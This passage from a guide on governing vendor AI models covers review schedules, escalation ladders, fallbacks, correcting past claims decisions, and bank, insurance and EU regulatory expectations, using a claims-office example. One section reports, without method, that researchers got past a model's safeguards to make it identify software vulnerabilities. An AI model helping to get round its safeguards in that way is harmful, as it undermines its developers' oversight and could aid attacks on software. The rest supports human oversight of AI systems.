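The main advantage of a calendar review is that it happens even if nobody has noticed a change. But it comes half an interval after the change on average, and it takes as much work in a quiet quarter as in a bad one. It can also miss a deadline. A vendor that gives 60 days' notice could announce a model's retirement the day after a quarterly review and switch the model off a month before the next one.

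OSFI lists scheduled reviews alongside its events, and evidence from hospitals supports using both. The deterioration model in Kopanitsa's study lost calibration within six months although nobody had changed it. A hospital that waited for a vendor's notice would have missed the decline, and a yearly review would have come late. The best early sign in that study was a jump in missing input fields, which a hospital could also treat as an event. The study doesn't establish the best interval between reviews.

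However often an office reviews a model, it should adjust the model only when a result crosses a limit the office set beforehand. Even if the office learned the truth about all 200 invalid claims in a month, the measured catch rate of a model that truly catches 80% would be more than 3 percentage points too high or too low by chance in about one month in four. An office that reset its threshold every time would mostly be responding to chance. A hospital that recalibrates often also risks lowering correct scores because the doctors' follow-up worked, as Feng and colleagues described.

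For the claims office, the events might be these:

| Event | What the office does | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor announces a change | Reruns the golden set on the new version, or on the live service if it can't get early access | Before the change, or the day it takes effect |
| The golden set catches 154 or fewer of 200 invalid claims | Holds a full review after the immediate response | 5 working days |
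| The vendor announces a retirement date | Plans the tests of a successor, then holds a full review of it | Plan within a week; review two weeks before the switch |
| A manager proposes a new use, such as refusing claims by score | Validates the model for that use | Before the first such decision |
| A new kind of claim passes 100 a month | Has examiners read 50 of the paid ones | 1 month |

An event review shouldn't postpone the next scheduled review unless it covered the whole agenda. Otherwise, frequent small vendor notices could delay the full review indefinitely.

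### The agenda

A full review at the claims office might have seven steps. The hours are rough estimates of staff time and add up to 40.

1. Read every vendor notice and changelog entry since the last review, and compare the version identifiers stored with the claims against the inventory. If an identifier changed without notice, record that as a finding. (2 hours)
2. Rerun the golden set and compare the result with the last run and with the last validation. An office that looked only at the last run could lose a few claims each time and never see a large fall. (3 hours)
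3. Test the assumption in each row of the control register. For the handwritten-receipt filter, an examiner would check a fresh sample of these claims to see whether the model still scores them too low. (10 hours)
4. Pool the quarter's random audits of paid claims, and have a second examiner reread 20 of those files without seeing the first verdict. (12 hours)
5. Ask each examiner where they overrule the model, which claims they have stopped reading closely and what workarounds they have invented. (4 hours)
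6. Remove measures that no longer lead to an action, and check when each remaining alarm last sounded. (3 hours)
7. Decide what to do, and sign the decision. (6 hours)

Pooling the step 4 audits over a quarter makes them more useful. If the office audits 50 paid claims a month from well below the threshold, it will have 150 after a quarter. At the rate before the update, it would expect fewer than one invalid claim among them and would find three or more in only about 3% of quarters. Three or more would therefore be a reason to suspect that the model has begun giving some of the worst claims very low scores. The second reading checks the auditors, who can become careless.

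The answers in step 5 need careful interpretation. According to the FDIC, a high override rate often means a model needs revision. That makes sense for a credit model whose recommendations staff normally follow. At the claims office, examiners clear three-quarters of the flagged claims even when the system works as intended, so a high overall rate is weak evidence of a problem. A more useful sign is that an examiner has begun to overrule the model on water damage, where she used to agree with it.

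Step 7 has four possible outcomes:

- **Continue.** The golden set, the audits and the register all show results within their limits.
- **Retune.** The model still puts claims in a useful order but the scores have moved, so the office resets the threshold, adjusts the filter to match and reruns the golden set.
- **Restrict.** The model fails on one kind of claim, so the office stops relying on it there. If that kind is water damage, examiners would read all 500 of those claims each month. They already read about 50, so this would add 450 files, or 225 hours.
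- **Stop.** The model misses too many invalid claims at any threshold the examiners could cope with, and the office switches to its fallback.

The record should include the model version, the results, the decision and its reasons, an owner and deadline for every action, and the date of the next review. It should also name the person who ran the tests and a different person who approved the result. The FDIC recommends that validators have no stake in the outcome and enough standing to get problems fixed. A small office without such a specialist could ask someone from finance, who would bear the cost of the wrongly paid claims, to question the evidence and sign the record.

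### How often to review

The update adds 60 missed claims a month. If only a scheduled review would catch the update, and it is equally likely to happen on any day, it goes unnoticed on average for half the time between reviews. With quarterly reviews, that is 1.5 months, or 90 additional missed claims.

The office can compare this loss with the time reviews take by measuring both in examiner hours. Its threshold of 0.80 implies that it was willing to spend about three hours of an examiner's time to catch one more invalid claim, so it can count each missed claim as three hours lost. The table assumes one such update a year. The short check consists of steps 1 and 2 of the agenda and takes 5 hours.

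| Interval | Extra claims missed: average (worst case) | Hours lost on average | Yearly total with full reviews | Yearly total with short checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 7 (14) | 21 | 2,101 | 281 |
| Monthly | 30 (60) | 90 | 570 | 150 |
| Quarterly | 90 (180) | 270 | 430 | 290 |
| Yearly | 360 (720) | 1,080 | 1,120 | 1,085 |

Among full reviews, quarterly ones cost least overall, because weekly reviews would take more than 2,000 hours a year to save a few hundred. Among short checks, monthly ones are cheapest. With u updates a year, a review that takes h hours and an interval of T months, the yearly total is

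90uT + 12h/T,

which is lowest when T = √(12h / 90u). That gives 2.3 months for the full review and about 25 days for the short check.

The office does best with a full review each quarter and a short check in each of the other eight months. The reviews and checks take 200 hours a year, and the average loss from the update is 90 hours, for a total of 290. With quarterly reviews alone, the total would be 430 hours. The short check is enough for this update because a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 50% is obvious in a golden set with 200 invalid claims. The office would still need the full review to detect the slow rise in convincing fraud.

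All this assumes that the alarms fail, and they usually won't. A working chart of daily flags would catch this update in about four days. But even if the alarms catch the planted faults in all 12 tests, the office can't rule out that they miss one real fault in five. At that rate, the review has to catch an update like this only once in five years, and the best interval for the short check lengthens to nearly two months. Checking every month instead would then make little difference, adding only about 12 hours a year compared with checking every second month.

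The time taken to fix a fault and the harm from each miss matter more. Losses continue until somebody fixes the problem, so scheduling a decision for two weeks after a review finds it adds about 28 missed claims. The three-hour figure applies to money paid to the wrong people. If a hospital's model misses patients who are becoming seriously ill, each miss does far more harm, and the same formula gives a much shorter review interval.

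### When a review becomes a ritual

After several reviews find nothing, staff tend to spend less time on the next one. They may copy last quarter's document, change the date and update two figures, and the meeting may shrink from an hour to ten minutes. If managers judge reviews by whether staff finish them on time, staff will meet the deadline whatever the quality. Participants in the workshops described this danger as *Goodhart's law*, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people use it as a target. One asked how anyone can trust internal compliance monitoring "when there are many compliance failures".

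The 2011 bank guidance contains the best test for an outsider of whether reviews have influence. According to the FDIC, one sign that validators have real influence is that a bank has repeatedly changed a model, or how it uses one, because of what they found. An auditor at the claims office could ask for the last three changes that resulted from a review.

Reviews that always end in "continue" may still be thorough. If one review in five should lead to a change, four in a row would all end in "continue" about 41% of the time, and 12 in a row about 7% of the time. One year of quarterly reviews without a change is therefore weak evidence of a problem, but three years without one need an explanation. A quota of changes would be a mistake, since reviewers could meet it by moving the threshold from 0.80 to 0.79 and back.

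Other checks are harder to satisfy without doing the work:

- The logs should show that the office reran the golden set before anyone signed the decision.
- The version in the record should match the identifier stored with that month's claims.
- If a past review ordered a change to the filter, the change should appear in the code by the deadline.
- The examiners should remember somebody asking them questions, and be able to recall what they answered.

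An auditor could finish all four in an afternoon. The last may reveal the most, because a manager can write a convincing summary of interviews that never took place.

### What supervisors expect

Bank supervisors, who have dealt with these questions for longer than most, have been moving away from fixed intervals. The 2011 guidance, known as SR 11-7, told banks to review each model "at least annually but more frequently if warranted". The yearly review could simply confirm that earlier validation work was still good enough, so banks did not have to validate every model every year. The regulators recommended full validation at "some fixed interval" without giving a number. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has since stressed that its guidance never required smaller community banks to validate models annually, according to its *Model Risk Management*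 (2026).

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) bases the timing of validation on the model's purpose, how often and how much it changes, the limits of the data and other practical constraints. The agencies replaced the 2011 guidance with SR 26-2 on 17 April 2026 and expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Under the guidance, banks should validate the models they buy and monitor their performance, even if the vendor won't share the code or data. The guidance isn't enforceable, and supervisors won't criticize a bank just for departing from it, but they can act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

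The agencies also left generative AI out of SR 26-2 because it is new and changing quickly. They expect banks to use their general risk management to guide their controls on it. The guidance therefore gives no specific help to a bank that assesses loan applications with a vendor's language model, one of the systems most exposed to updates without notice. The agencies plan to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a consultancy's summary, still described that request as planned.

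The old minimum of one review a year gave validators grounds to object when a busy manager wanted to skip a year. A bank that sets its own interval can keep lengthening it. But a year was always too long for a system like the claims office's, where it would allow an average of 360 extra missed claims, and a manager might have assumed that meeting the minimum was enough.

Canada's *Guideline E-23* is the most relevant to an insurer. It takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers life insurers and property and casualty companies as well as banks. During the consultation, some firms with potentially hundreds of models asked how often to review them. In the letter accompanying the guideline, Munipalle replied for OSFI that the frequency should depend on each model's risk rating, without setting a number. Firms also asked for a grace period to validate vendor updates already in use, and OSFI refused.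 A firm may still have an exceptions policy that allows limited use of a model before validation is complete. Munipalle adds that a firm should get approval before it implements a model change, and again after each periodic review.

This standard is hard to meet for a customer who uses an alias, because a silent update takes effect before the customer knows about it. A Canadian insurer would have good reason to pin a snapshot, negotiate advance notice or limit what the model can decide.

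The Prudential Regulation Authority's SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), has applied in the UK since 17 May 2024. It covers all models that inform business decisions, whatever the technology, at banks, building societies and certain investment firms with permission to use their own models to calculate the capital they must hold, but not at insurers. How often a model is validated depends on its tier, a grade based on its importance and complexity, but firms must assess their own management of models against the principles every year. They should also monitor a vendor's model using their own outcomes rather than rely on the vendor's test results alone.

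The regulator's April 2026 amendment to SS1/23 extended it to the models that banks use for stress tests, according to Lagan's *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23*. The April version keeps the yearly self-assessment and the expectations about vendors, according to *PRA SS1/23 and Third-Party AVMs* (2026) by Andrew Gadsden, a seller of property valuation models.

| Guidance | How often to review a model | Vendors' models | Generative AI | Status |
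|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, SR 11-7 (FDIC) | At least once a year | Included | Not addressed | Replaced in April 2026 |
| US, SR 26-2 (Federal Reserve) | The bank decides | Included | Excluded | Current; not enforceable |
| Canada, E-23 (OSFI) | By risk rating, and after listed events | Included, with no grace period for updates | Included | From 1 May 2027 |
| UK, SS1/23 (Prudential Regulation Authority) | By model tier | Included | No exclusion by technology | Current; amended April 2026 |

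In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published voluntary guidance called *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. Ongoing quality monitoring is one of its seven elements.

The firms that wrote to OSFI about their hundreds of models had a point, which helps explain why supervisors hesitate to specify a review interval. A company with 300 models that spent 40 hours reviewing each one every quarter would need 48,000 hours a year, the work of about 27 full-time staff. If it kept the quarterly reviews for the 30 models that could do the most harm and gave the other 270 a 5-hour check once a year, it would need 6,150 hours, or three to four full-time staff.

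## Escalate, fall back and correct past decisions

When a test on the golden set confirms that the claims model now misses too many invalid claims, somebody has to restrict the model, replace it or switch it off. The office then has to find the claims it got wrong in the meantime. Both jobs go faster if the office has settled beforehand who decides, how long they have and what takes the model's place.

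### The escalation ladder

This ladder starts from the alarm for a fall in the number of flagged claims:

| Level | Trigger | Who decides | Time limit | Action | If the limit passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Second look | 11 or fewer flags a day, two days running | Claims analyst | Next working day | Check that the data are current and rerun the golden set | The alarm moves to level 2 |
| 2. More human review | The golden set catches 154 or fewer of 200 invalid claims | Manager responsible for the model | Same day | Examiners read the 22 highest-scoring claims each day, whatever the scores; the manager proposes a new threshold | The examiners start anyway |
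| 3. Earlier version | No workable threshold catches 160 | Head of claims | 1 working day | Return to the previous snapshot, with its own threshold, prompt and filter | The engineer on duty makes the switch |
| 4. Suspension | No earlier version is available or passes the test | Head of risk, or a deputy | 4 hours | Stop using the scores and start the fallback | The software holds claims above a set sum until somebody answers |

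Level 2 requires few extra resources. The examiners have time for about 22 files a day, but since the update they have received only ten. If the update kept the claims in the same order, reading the top 22 restores the old catch rate the same day, before anyone has agreed on a new threshold.

Without the last column, the model would keep running whenever a manager didn't answer. The office should write down what happens by default, and choose defaults it can reverse. For example, an engineer can undo a switch of versions in minutes. Holding every claim could delay hundreds of honest claimants because one person was out of reach for a day, so the final default holds only large claims.

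Some faults should skip the intermediate levels of escalation. If the parser begins returning 0 for every claim, for example, the analyst needs permission to call the head of risk directly.

The time limits also have to account for the hours when the software runs but staff are away. If an alarm sounds on a Friday evening, the analyst has until Monday evening to respond. By then the office has processed about 1,000 more claims, and has paid about six more invalid ones than it would have before the update. That may be tolerable here, but a hospital would need someone on call.

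### Who can stop the model

The head of claims is responsible for how quickly the office pays. Payments got faster after the update, and suspending the model would slow them by the afternoon and visibly lengthen the queue. The 60 extra invalid claims a month aren't counted in anyone's performance figures. Even an honest manager in that position will tend to ask for another week of data before suspending the model.

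The last level of escalation belongs to the head of risk because that person's performance doesn't depend on the number of claims paid. The head of claims is consulted but can't veto the decision.

The head of risk might suspend the model too readily, because they know less about the daily work and bear none of the consequences of a needless stop. Two rules help. The head of risk needs the golden-set result before stopping anything, except in an emergency. Restarting then requires both signatures and a catch of at least 160 out of 200.

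### Stopping wrongly and waiting too long

Let p be the probability that the model has failed, W the harm that each further day does if it has, and C the cost of a day without it. Stopping is worthwhile when pW is greater than C, or

p > C / W.

If W is 50 times C, a 2% chance of failure is enough to justify falling back. Some hospital systems may be like this, because a missed patient can die, while staff may be able to manage without the model for a day.

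The claims office is at the other extreme. Reading every claim would take about 156 extra hours a day (C). Even a useless model would let through only the 6.7 invalid claims that arrive each day. The old threshold implies that each of these is worth three examiner hours, so the loss would be about 20 hours a day (W). C is nearly eight times W, so the office shouldn't read every claim even if it is certain the model has failed.

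The office could suspend the model and still read only 650 files a month, but it would need another way to choose them. If examiners picked files at random, they would find about 13 invalid claims, while the updated model finds 100. A model that has got worse may still be much better than its replacement, and the office can't tell unless it has measured the replacement too.

So for this update, escalation should stop at level 2. Suspension makes sense when the scores are meaningless, when the vendor withdraws the model, or when the model treats some group of claimants unfairly. The count of invalid claims does not measure that unfairness.

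Waiting a few hours for better evidence is also usually cheap. Rerunning the golden set takes less than a day, and in that time the office pays about two extra invalid claims.

### The sepsis alert at the University of Michigan

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a model that warned staff of possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, had developed the model, and many American hospitals used it.

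According to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021), nurses reported too many alerts, and the university paused the alerts between three and four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient. The hospital's clinical AI governing committee made the decision. Its chair co-wrote *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, which attributes the spurious alerts to the pandemic's effect on who was in hospital. Fever no longer pointed to bacterial sepsis in the way the model had learned.

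Wong and colleagues later counted the alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's:

| Week beginning | Patients | Alerts a day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before the first COVID-19 case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |

Two weeks after the first case, the number of alerts had risen by only 13% because the hospitals had far fewer patients, but the share of patients with an alert had already risen by more than half. A team charting the share would have had a clear warning about a week before a team charting the count.

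It is less certain that the alerts were wrong, because Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy. They point out that hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct. They add that even accurate alerts can disrupt care when staff are short, and that many hospitals' procedures for sepsis assume a bacterial cause. The committee could justify a pause on those grounds without settling whether the alerts were accurate. The two accounts also share an author, Karandeep Singh of Michigan.

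Michigan's problem came from a change in the patients, and nobody has suggested that a silent update caused it, but the same route from the ward to the committee would work for either cause. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, in *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, recommend a process for frontline staff to flag a suspected shift and prompt a formal review by the committee. The letter itself adds that staff who report a concern should hear that someone has noted it and, where appropriate, acted on it. Otherwise they may not report the next one.

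### Fallbacks, and how each one fails

An older snapshot is the easiest fallback, because the office already has a threshold, a prompt and a filter that fit it. It is unavailable if the vendor has retired that version, or if the customer uses an alias and the vendor never offered the earlier version under its own name. Even when the old snapshot still runs, the claims may have changed. If the office validated a version before it began insuring electric bicycles, that validation did not test the version on electric bicycle claims. The office should therefore rerun the golden set, with some recent claims added, on the old version before sending it live work.

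Going back takes time as well. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the earlier GPT-4o in 2025, and it owned the model.

A second vendor protects against the loss of the first one, provided that the two don't depend on the same underlying model. This usually fails because nobody has validated the second model. Its scores mean something different from the first model's, so a threshold of 0.80 might flag half the claims or none, and the prompt and the parser may need rewriting too. To keep the second model ready, the office could run the golden set on it every quarter and have it score 1,000 live claims a month without using the results in decisions. That many claims is enough to find roughly which score would flag the top 6.5%. The legal work, such as getting permission to send claimants' medical details to another company, has to come first because it can take longer than the emergency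 lasts.

An office can't fall back on manual work if it no longer has the staff to do it. Reading all 10,000 claims would take 5,000 hours a month, the work of more than 30 full-time examiners, and the office has about two. The silent update could have made the shortage worse, because it cut the examiners' reading from 325 hours a month to 148, and a manager might have let one of them go before anyone learned why the queue was so short.

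The realistic manual fallback is a simple rule that keeps the workload at about 22 files a day. Examiners might read the claims for the largest sums, plus two or three at random. This would miss many small invalid claims, but the office would know which claims it had chosen not to read. It can estimate the rule's catch rate in advance by applying the rule to the golden set and to past audits. It should also use the rule for one day each quarter, partly because examiners who see only flagged claims forget what ordinary ones look like.

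### The loss of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's customers lost access to a model in a single evening in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Claude Fable 5 and a less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June. On Friday 12 June, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. In its first statement, which Willison (2026) reproduced the next day, it said the order had arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time and that its other models were unaffected.

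Anthropic says the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. The company disputes that this was dangerous, since several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities in its own tests. No customer had caused the loss, and no notice period applied.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July, after about 18 days. It promised only that access would return as quickly as possible for customers who used the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

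The claims office would have had about 6,000 claims to decide over 18 days. Because Anthropic's other models kept running, a customer who had saved the threshold and prompt for an earlier model could have gone back to it that night. A customer whose only fallback was a second product built on Fable 5 would have lost both products. The case is good evidence of how suddenly a model can disappear, but it is weak evidence of the harm caused by losing an established one, because Fable 5 had been available for three days and probably few organisations had come to rely on it for decisions.

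The model also came back with a stricter safety classifier, which Anthropic said would block more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. IBTimes UK reported in *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* that the debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9 when a benchmark group called BridgeMind reran its tests. Nobody has independently verified those results, and insurance claims are much less likely than code to set off a cybersecurity filter. But Opus 4.8 would score any claim that did, and the office had set no threshold for that model. A restored model therefore needs the same tests as a new one before it is used again.

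### Correcting past decisions

If the alarms had failed and the office had relied on quarterly reviews alone, it would have discovered the update after 45 days on average. By then it would have paid about 14,556 claims without anyone reading them. About 150 of those would have been invalid, 90 more than the old version would have let through.

The office should first stop the loss by moving to level 2, and only then look back. It has three ways to choose which files to read again:

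| Method | Files to read | Hours | Invalid claims found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read every claim paid unread | 14,556 | 7,278 | 150 |
| Rescore stored claims with the old version | 531, and at most 975 | 266 to 488 | 90 if the order of claims is unchanged |
| Use the new version's stored scores, from 0.716 up to 0.80 | 531 | 266 | 90 if the order is unchanged, otherwise fewer |

At 650 a month, the old version would have flagged 975 claims in 45 days. If the update kept the claims in the same order, examiners have already read 444 of these, which leaves 531. If the update changed the order, examiners have read fewer of them and have more left to read, up to all 975.

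Rescoring works only if the old version still runs and the office kept the photographs, other inputs, prompt, settings and filter it used at the time. An office that deletes photographs after 30 days can properly rescore only claims from the last 30 days. It helps to also recheck claims that rescore slightly below 0.80, because the old version's scores vary a little from run to run.

Rescoring can also show when the vendor updated the model, which the office may not know. Before the update, examiners had read nearly every claim that the old version scores at 0.80 or more. After it, some claims with those scores went unread. The office can rescore claims backwards in time until it stops finding these unread claims.

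Examiners can still use the third method if the old version is gone, because it needs no rescoring, but it depends on the order being unchanged. To test that, they could read a random 300 of the other 14,025 paid claims. If the order is unchanged, they should find one or two invalid claims, and would find four or more only about 4% of the time. Four or more would suggest that the new version gives some invalid claims very low scores, and that the recheck has to cover more claims.

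Reading the 531 files takes about three hours for each invalid claim found, the same rate the office accepted when it set its threshold. But finding an invalid claim after payment is worth less, because some of the money will be unrecoverable, so the office might sensibly read only the larger claims. An examiner should read a claim's file before anyone writes to the claimant, because 441 of the 531 claims are valid.

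The old version would also have missed the remaining 60 invalid claims. The office accepted that loss when it chose the threshold, and the update is no new reason to look for them.

A system that refuses people needs a different approach. Suppose a bank's updated model had wrongly turned down loan applicants for 45 days. The applicants would have no way of knowing that the model had changed, and some would have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate. The bank can find them by rescoring, as the claims office does, but it should reopen their cases itself and not wait for appeals. It also shouldn't limit the search by the hours it takes, because the applicant bears most of the cost of each mistake.

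### What the EU AI Act requires

In the European Union, some of these steps will become legal duties for systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. The Act distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system or has it developed, from the *deployer*, which uses it. The claims office would be a deployer. Whether its system is high-risk depends on the list of uses in Annex III, and the office should take legal advice on that first.

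Under the duties listed on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk as defined by the Act, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend use. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The law firm Taylor Wessing describes the relevant risks as those to health, safety or fundamental rights. Paying too many invalid claims probably wouldn't count, but treating one group of claimants with unjustified suspicion might.

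Article 26 also covers who can stop the system. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, an unofficial copy of the text, says the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", as well as support. An analyst who can see the problem but can't reach anyone with the power to act would not meet that description.

Article 72 requires the provider to monitor the system after sale, following a written plan in the technical documentation. Article 73 requires it to report serious incidents to the authorities.

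The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the part of the AI Act that contains Article 26, but not the part that contains Articles 72 and 73.

| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 26: monitor, suspend and inform | Deployer | 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III; 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I |
| Article 72: monitor after sale | Provider | 2 August 2026, the Act's general date |
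| Article 73: report serious incidents | Provider | 2 August 2026, the Act's general date |

FPF (2026), a privacy research organisation, also treats the general date as unchanged in its timeline, except for provisions with their own dates. According to *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, Articles 72 and 73 have applied since 2 August 2026 to providers of high-risk systems in certain regulated products.

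It is less clear how much effect those two articles have yet. The Omnibus also postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk. Under the amended Article 111, the Act covers a high-risk system that was on the market or in use before the postponed date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, that exempts most of today's systems for now, which is hard to reconcile with the tracker's conclusion. A vendor should ask a lawyer before relying on either reading.

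Under Article 111, the Act begins to apply to an older high-risk system if the vendor significantly changes its design after the postponed date. The provider then has to meet all the requirements, including a formal assessment. This could include a silent update, but the recital that explains the rule doesn't mention replacing the underlying model. A customer could ask its vendor to state in writing whether it regards each new version as a significant change. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

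The European Union also dropped the compulsory template it had intended for providers' monitoring plans. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Article 26 begins to apply to the uses in Annex III three months later, so deployers who want to see what their vendors will monitor may have little time to read the guidance first.

According to Taylor Wessing, deployers must also keep any automatically generated system logs they control for at least six months. That would cover the 45 days in the example. But the office could not rescore a claim from a log that holds only the time, the version and the score, so it has to keep the inputs as well, for as long as data protection law allows.
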